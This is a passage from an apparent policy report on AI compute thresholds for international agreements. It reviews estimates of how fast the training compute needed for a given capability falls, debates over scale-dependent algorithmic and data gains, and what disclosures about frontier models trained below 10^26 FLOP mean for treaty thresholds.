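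Benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two, which makes models from different years hard to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

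They then related capability to training compute F, using natural logarithms:

C_m = k × log F_m + b_m

Here k is how much capability increases with additional compute, and b_m is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute required for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and got an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. This implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

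Because k appears in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimated rate a lot. Estimating k from the oldest Llama generation gives 5× a year, from the second 4×, and from Llama 3.1 20×. If added compute improved capability less, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1× to 50× a year, based on only twelve models.

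The 6× figure describes models at the frontier of capability. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best methods for their time, whatever their size, their central estimate rose to 9×. That figure is arguably more relevant to an agreement.

Their appendix contains two further estimates. One, a plain regression of capability on compute and release date, gives 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so the regression can't easily separate their effects.

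The other method measures catch-up directly. Ho and colleagues divided capability into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they fitted a line through the first model and every later model that used less compute than all its predecessors. Across ten bands, required compute fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two highest results, 300× and 400×, come from overlapping bands that probably share models. The researchers consider this method quite unreliable and use it only as a check.

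### Scher's direct estimate

Scher (2025) argues in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the direct method deserves more weight. Scher, also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, considers it the most intuitive way to measure catch-up and notes that it uses more models than the twelve behind the 6× figure.

The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company's Intelligence Index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each multiple of five points on the index, Scher listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The table gives the results for models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as confident or likely.

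| Index score of at least | Yearly fall in required compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January – September 2025 |
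| 40 | 17× | 6 | January – September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February – September 2025 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | August – September 2025 |

The median is 16× a year. Scher also calculated an average of the logarithms with subjective weights, giving no weight to the last three rows. The result was 57×, which is rounded to "60×" in the title. The median is the better summary because the weighted average depends heavily on one row, the one for a score of 45. Without that row, the weighted average would be about 25×.

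That row starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. This gap makes the line considerably steeper because the line covers only seven months, and converting the slope to a yearly rate magnifies the effect, even though nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in the week between the two releases.

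Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the result. The method looks for the smallest training run at each capability level, so it picks out any model whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few such errors, which Scher then corrected. Limiting the data to models with confident estimates gives a median of 13×, while using all models gives 70×.

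Taking other evidence into account, Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Part of that evidence is about the price of using models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by 5× to 10× a year, and they attributed about 3× of this to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Scher treats this as a small reason to expect a lower rate for training too, although the two quantities aren't directly comparable.

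### Two Qwen models

Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. With an extra 10% for post-training, its training compute is

1.1 × 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The same method gives a training compute of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less than the first model's. Alibaba released it about seven and a half months after the first model, and it scored higher than that model when used in reasoning mode.

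An elevenfold fall in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 46× a year. The same fall would take 7.1 months at 57× a year, about ten months at 16×, and more than two years at 3×. Within this one family, progress was much faster than the historical rate, and the compute needed for a given capability fell from above 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's proposed ban begins, to below it.

The newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the run cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Some of the compute apparently saved in training is therefore spent when the model runs. This can't explain all of the saving, because the two base models were also very close in capability before any training in following instructions or reasoning. Still, this is one pair of models from one developer, and Scher chose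 them partly because both were unusually efficient for their time.

### Epoch AI's best guess

Epoch AI's essay reviews these estimates and gives a best guess that the compute needed falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess covers all training compute, including post-training, and the essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its main argument for a rate of at least several-fold a year is that quite different methods all support one.

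A simpler comparison supports the lower part of the range. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Epoch AI estimates that compute efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year.

Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, so nobody can fit a reliable trend. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on tests such as GPQA, but we can't infer an annual rate from a single step.

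| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly 2023–2025, frontier models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same, direct method | Catch-up within capability bands | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
| The same, regression | All models with compute estimates | 20× | 7× to 40× |
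| Scher, direct method | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16× (median) | 2× to 30,000× |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up in the coming year | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and those for the two direct methods simply span the lowest to highest results.

### Outliers and unstable slopes

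Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, argued, among other objections, that two inefficient models drove the result of Scher's analysis. Shah thought Meta and xAI had made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute when they trained Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, so almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough by comparison. He suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like these and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

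Scher responded by rerunning the analysis without both models. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. In the rows for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which involve neither model, the compute needed fell by 17× to 26× a year. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but said the weighted average had changed a lot for the removal of only two data points. Shah also noticed that the row for a score of 25 depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters whose high score nobody in the exchange could explain.

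Shah also objected that the method is unreliable because choices that shouldn't matter have a large effect on its results, which range from almost no change to many thousandfold. In the version with only confident compute estimates, one row shows a fall of 1.2× a year and another 19,000×. When Scher included models with uncertain estimates, one row reached 2.65 × 10^16. Scher agreed that no exact number deserves much confidence, but argued that even the lower results are mostly above 3×, so that figure clearly needs to be revised upward. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up.

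They still disagreed about how far benchmark scores exaggerate progress. Shah gave three reasons to think they do. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, test questions may leak into training data, and reasoning models gain points by using more compute for each answer. There is some evidence on the first. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that large developers advertise with ones they ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, compared with yearly progress of 0.55 units, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tuning may therefore inflate the measured rate of progress somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for most of it, except perhaps for a small developer eager to look good.

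The third reason depends on how an agreement would define danger. Scher thinks a criminal can usually afford a few dollars of extra computation per task, in which case a small model that reasons at length is as useful as a larger one that answers directly. Shah replied that current models are still far from catastrophically dangerous, and that running costs do matter for the most demanding tasks they can do now.

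### Differences between developers

Whitfill's main objection applies to the statistical estimates, including one by the Epoch AI essay's author. They assume that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if all developers were equally good at any one time. Whitfill argued that this could bias the results in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated. The essay calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

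The direct method has a similar problem when it compares models from different laboratories. Laboratory A might need 10^24 FLOP to reach a capability, while laboratory B, which has worse methods, needs 10^25. If B releases its model six months before A, a line through the two models shows the required compute falling tenfold in half a year, or a hundredfold in a year, although neither laboratory has improved. Ho and colleagues give the real example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

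In the imaginary case, the required compute was 10^24 FLOP from the start, because A could already have trained the model with that much. The starting point was too high, but the small run at the end is still real. A's model alone is enough to show a negotiator that somebody can now reach the capability with 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who uses the slope to predict the next year's fall, however, will overestimate it.

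Missing data cause similar errors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few compute figures, so Scher's lines omit many of their models. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute. With a reliable estimate for o1, the line for that level would have started lower and fallen less steeply. Shah expected missing models to generally bias the estimates downwards, because the most efficient developers are the ones missing.

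### Should distilled models count?

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues excluded models they believed were distilled. They wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up, because a realistic rate has to include the gains from using existing models to train later ones, which developers will do unless something stops them.

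Scher's argument is better for a compute list, because a student model can fall below the threshold even if a teacher helped train it, at least if the rule ignores the teacher's compute. Ho and colleagues' reason makes more sense for frontier progress, since the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

Excluding distilled models made surprisingly little difference. When Ho and colleagues put them back, their central estimate was about 5× a year instead of 6×, and the results for individual model families changed only slightly. They also warn that developers often don't disclose distillation, and that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Some distilled models therefore probably remained in the data after the exclusion, which would make the comparison less informative.

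### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each turned their view into a forecast, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. The model scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both forecasters predicted the lowest training compute of any model that would reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

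| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | about 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | about 13× |

Shah's and Scher's forecasts are very close, despite their long disagreement. Shah took Scher's data at face value for his forecast, but expected the result to overstate real catch-up, for the reasons above. Both forecasts imply that a capability which needed a training run large enough to be banned under MIRI's proposal would, within a year, need one well inside the range that MIRI would only monitor.

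The date has passed, but neither forecast appears to have a published result. They are hard to settle, partly because Artificial Analysis revises the tests in its index, so a score of 65 on a later version is a different standard from 65 in December 2025. A fair comparison would require either running newer models on the ten original tests or using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's own score on the new version as the bar. It would also require credible estimates of the compute used to train the small models that clear the bar, including any post-training.

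Even a clear result might not show who was right, because Shah's interval lies entirely within Scher's. It could still provide evidence about the older rate of 3× a year. At that rate, the smallest successful run would have needed about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above Shah's interval but inside Scher's. At Epoch AI's rate of 10× a year, it would have needed 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have surprised neither forecaster.

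### Progress has sped up

All of these estimates fit a constant yearly rate to past data, but there is now good evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed at least once, and probably twice, since 2023.

The first change came in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone*, began to rise almost twice as fast in April of that year. Ho and colleagues found much the same change in their own data, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so their finding is weak evidence alone, but other measures sped up too, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

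The evidence for the second change comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The first acceleration came at about the start of that period, so this doubling is in addition to it.

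METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the speed-up is only 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models.

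Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. Readers can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

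If compute isn't responsible, the yearly efficiency gain must have risen, possibly by a lot. The formula from *A Rosetta Stone* gives a rough idea of how much. Of the 0.55 units of yearly progress, better methods supplied about 0.30 and additional compute the other 0.25. If total progress sped up by a factor of 1.1 while compute's contribution stayed the same, the efficiency gain would rise from 6× a year to about 8×. A factor of 1.4 would raise it to about 22×, and a factor of 1.9 to about 110×. These figures shouldn't be taken as estimates, because they apply one group's constants to another group's index and assume that k hasn't changed. But they show that modestly different estimates of the pace of capability can imply enormously different estimates of required compute.

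The acceleration METR measured is also frontier progress at a single company, so its effect on the catch-up rate depends on how quickly other developers can follow. Better frontier models make better teachers for distillation, and assistants that speed up research at Anthropic can do the same for its customers. But Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers, and methods that stay secret can't improve small training runs elsewhere. Catch-up could therefore lag for a while and then speed up sharply once the methods spread.

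Negotiators can therefore defend a constant rate most easily over short periods. A central estimate of 10× to 20× a year fits the catch-up data from 2023 to 2025 better than 3×, but people did most of the research in that period. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If that happens, a rate fitted to the 2023–2025 data could be out of date before an agreement based on it takes effect.

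## Do efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones?

A yearly efficiency gain such as 10× is an average over training runs of very different sizes, while a compute threshold is set at one size. Most estimates of these gains assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run, but experiments since late 2025 suggest that some improvements save a far larger share in large runs than in small ones, and others do the opposite. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP could therefore become less effective more slowly or more quickly than the average implies.

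### Shifting the curve and steepening it

On a graph of capability against training compute, a scale-independent improvement moves the curve sideways. If it saves a factor of 4 in a small run, it does the same in a huge one. A scale-dependent improvement also changes the curve's slope, so the saving depends on the size of the run. The invented figures below show the compute saved by three new methods.

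| Size of the new run (FLOP) | Constant gain | Growing gain | Shrinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4× | 2× | 8× |
| 10^22 | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| 10^24 | 4× | 8× | 2× |
| 10^26 | 4× | 16× | 1× |

A researcher who tested all three methods at 10^22 FLOP would find them equally good, but at 10^26 FLOP one gives a 16× efficiency gain and another gives none.

When a method's gains grow with scale, algorithms can also seem to be improving when they aren't. Suppose every developer adopts the second method, nobody improves it, and the largest runs then grow from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The efficiency of the largest runs, measured against the old method, would double even though the algorithms hadn't changed. A developer who stayed at 10^22 FLOP would gain nothing. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the older estimate of roughly 3× a year is mostly an artefact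 of this kind.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The main evidence that efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time. No single swap changed efficiency by as much as 4×, and several changed it by less than 1.2×. The effects also didn't simply multiply. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but the measured reduction was only 1.33. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than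 it did in a Model T.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM was the leading design for language models before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can relate each token directly to earlier ones. To reach the same loss, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

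The reason is a difference in slope. For each design, the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 falls as a power of compute:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

The revised version of the paper gives α as 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer with its 2017 components has an α of 0.089, so its curve is almost parallel to the modern Transformer's.

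The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 rule, Kaplan scaling, put too much into model size. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from known formulas, without training new models, that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

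All the changes together, extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, gave a 21,400× efficiency gain over an LSTM. Replacing the LSTM accounted for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×. Because gains multiply, their shares are compared on a log scale, where these two changes account for 91% of the total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates the gain over the same eight years for a developer who never exceeded 10^18 FLOP. It drops to 155×, or about 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×, and most of it still comes from the switch to Transformers.

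### How far the extrapolation holds

All of these large totals are extrapolated from small experiments. The Transformer runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, so an estimate at 10^23 FLOP extends the LSTM curve by about six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The revised paper puts the total gain by 2023 at 3,360×, down from 6,930× in the earlier version. The estimate is sensitive to the difference between the two slopes. If that difference were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress has favoured large runs. That seems right for the switch from LSTMs, but it is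 too strong for AI progress in general, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training.

Closer to treaty thresholds, there is better evidence about the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues treated its efficiency gain as a constant 2×. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain rises with compute. They predicted that it would exceed 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and tested this by training two models on the same trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. By the usual rule (6 × parameters used per token × training tokens), the two runs took about 5 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP respectively.

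So an efficiency gain can grow with scale and still be large at the bottom of the compute range that would be monitored under MIRI's draft. This dependence on scale limits the gains from most of these methods more at 10^20 FLOP than at 10^24, where they already work well.

Some efficiency gains shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best one cut training compute by a factor of 1.4 for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion.

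### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues scored every model on how well it predicted the same kind of web text it had trained on, so their test can't measure the benefit of a better dataset. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most of the true algorithmic improvements of recent years.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other settings), from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

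At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the period, well short of the 44× expected from multiplying the two results. The yearly gain is also only about half the older estimate of 3×.

These results conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the largest architectural gain came before their first year. Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTM but couldn't measure gains from better data. Each study therefore captured little of the main effect the other found.

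The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment were also 100,000 times smaller than the runs that MIRI's draft would ban. Tests of that size can rank datasets and recipes for tiny models on simple questions, but they can't measure progress in long reasoning, which tiny models hardly do, or in techniques whose main purpose is to stop very large runs from breaking down. The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, code and legal texts, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES covers little of that material. Patel and Han also tested only collected web and document text, not data written by other models.

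### Does better data still help at 10^24 FLOP?

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in larger models because they have more capacity to spare for poor text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found strong support for this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough.

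That reversal happens far above any proposed threshold. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text becomes the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP, a million times MIRI's ban. Unfiltered text is better only once a developer has enough compute to exhaust the good text. With the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP would train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The developer could take all of that text from one heavily filtered version of Common Crawl, which holds 3.8 trillion tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 18 trillion tokens, so the developer would have to repeat text or use lower-quality text. Many developers train smaller models on more text than this ratio recommends, and they would run short of filtered text at lower compute.

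Few measurements exist near this range. Gundlach and colleagues cite one large comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most common web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3. The creators of the best dataset claimed a 10× gain. So filtering probably helps less as runs grow, but it still helps at 10^22 FLOP, and there is no sign that the benefit would disappear by 10^24.

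Distillation, or training on text written by stronger models, favours small runs even more clearly, since its advantage is largest when the student model's compute is limited. It can also give small models gains that otherwise appear only in large ones. Forethought thinks it likely, though unproven, that reinforcement learning on reasoning works much better in large models, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed in much this way, but small models trained on R1's written solutions learned to reason without the compute needed to discover the skill themselves.

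### What this means for a low threshold

If most future gains grow with scale, a cap on the size of training runs will stay effective for longer than the yearly averages suggest. Suppose a year's new methods cut the compute needed at 10^26 FLOP by a factor of 10, and the saving depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer's did. At 10^24 FLOP, the same methods would save only about 1.7×. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take nearly nine years to fall a hundredfold, instead of two. Forethought concludes that such a cap would make the research restrictions in MIRI's draft less necessary. The draft assumes that the compute needed falls 3× a year.

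Efficiency gains that come from data can weaken even a low compute threshold. Selected or teacher-written text works at least as well in a run of 10^23 FLOP as in one of 10^25, and a rule that counts operations doesn't measure the improvement.

Since 2012, the gains that grow with scale have probably been the larger share. That history is a poor guide to the coming years because today's small runs already use Transformers, the Chinchilla correction and often a mixture of experts, which can't lower the required compute a second time. Between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, better data, including text written by stronger models, looks likely to contribute the larger share of future gains. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

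The two Qwen models from the catch-up estimates support the same conclusion. Growth in compute can't have produced the newer model's elevenfold saving, because its training run was the smaller of the two. But the newer model used a mixture of experts, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the saving came from data. The judgement in favour of data is tentative, and a new architecture with a steeper curve could overturn it.

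### An experiment that would decide it

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes the core of a suitable test, using made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, which implies a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

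For a treaty, researchers would have to repeat this at several sizes and vary the data separately, as Patel and Han did. A minimal version would test an old and a new recipe on each of three datasets (older web text, newer filtered text and text written by a stronger model) at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, those 18 runs would cost about $4.7 million, before any tuning or repetition. The tests should include the abilities on the capability list, since the data that helps most with those may differ from the data that helps most on easy multiple-choice questions.

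Davidson suspects that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish results of this kind. Negotiators would benefit most from knowing how much compute teacher-written text saves at each training size. If the saving were as large at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^24, lowering the threshold would cover more models at first but wouldn't slow its erosion.

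## Have models already reached frontier capability below the thresholds?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Outside estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote at about the same time that many of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure.

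### The thresholds these models fall under

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models of 2026 are therefore not frontier models under these laws, though some were among the best in the world when they came out.

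Anthropic may still be subject to California's SB 53, which regulates developers. According to National Law Review, anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. A single training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough to qualify.

Some of these Claude models might also fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Anthropic's statements don't establish that. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would be half the American threshold but five times the European one and fifty times the limit in MIRI's draft. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

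Earlier evidence also suggested that 10^26 was too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which led its capabilities index when OpenAI released it in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 and scored lower, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok 4 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative. Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence because it comes from a company that knows its own compute totals.

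### Does this undermine compute-based agreements?

In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example is Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing is safe only if the authorities monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of those advances. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user in the thread concluded more narrowly that covert projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause can't last as long.

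Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied that the claim covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did use more than that. The models below that level would then be mainly the Opus 4 series. This still fits the claim about advancing the frontier, since Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on Epoch AI's index when Anthropic released it in February 2026, compared with 154.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro two months earlier.

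Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the disclosure lowers his estimate at least threefold. Better algorithms may not explain all of the difference. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic trained at a higher numerical precision than he had assumed, and chips perform fewer operations per second at higher precision. His estimate of the number of chips therefore falls only by half. A covert project has to hide its chips, so the disclosure helps such a project less than the drop in FLOP suggests.

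Nesov also argues that the effect on an agreement depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods developed since then save a factor of three, another developer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both numbers are guesses, but the point about scale is sound. By the arithmetic behind MIRI's limit of 16 H100 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 12,000 of those chips for 100 days at full speed. Inspectors able to find clusters of a few hundred chips would also find a cluster of that size.

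The disclosure is more damaging to agreements with high thresholds. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. If so, the bans at 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* might never stop anyone, and any restraint would have to come from their licensing bands, which start at 10^25.

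Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 1% of that. A developer can therefore have an enormous amount of compute without ever doing a training run that exceeds the threshold.

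### Open models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

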